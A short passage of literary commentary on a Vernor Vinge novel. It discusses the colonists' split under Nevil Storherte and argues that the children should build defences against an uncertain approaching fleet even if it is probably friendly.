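Vinge makes the dispute easier for the reader to judge by giving the doubters a bad leader. Nevil Storherte, who takes over from Ravna, is secretly behind the kidnapping of three young children and conspires with the colony's enemies. But his dishonesty doesn't make his followers wrong. Nearly half the children leave with him to found their own settlement, and many of them presumably just want to go home.

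The children could be right to doubt Ravna's story and still be wrong to stop preparing. If the fleet is a rescue party, building defences will have delayed better medicine by some years, but if it belongs to the Blight, an undefended planet will be destroyed. Even if they think there is an 80 percent chance that the fleet is friendly, the remaining 20 percent is more than enough reason to build defences, and they can keep arguing about Pham while they do it. They can't wait to see who is right, because only the fleet's arrival would convince everyone, and by then it would be too late to build anything.
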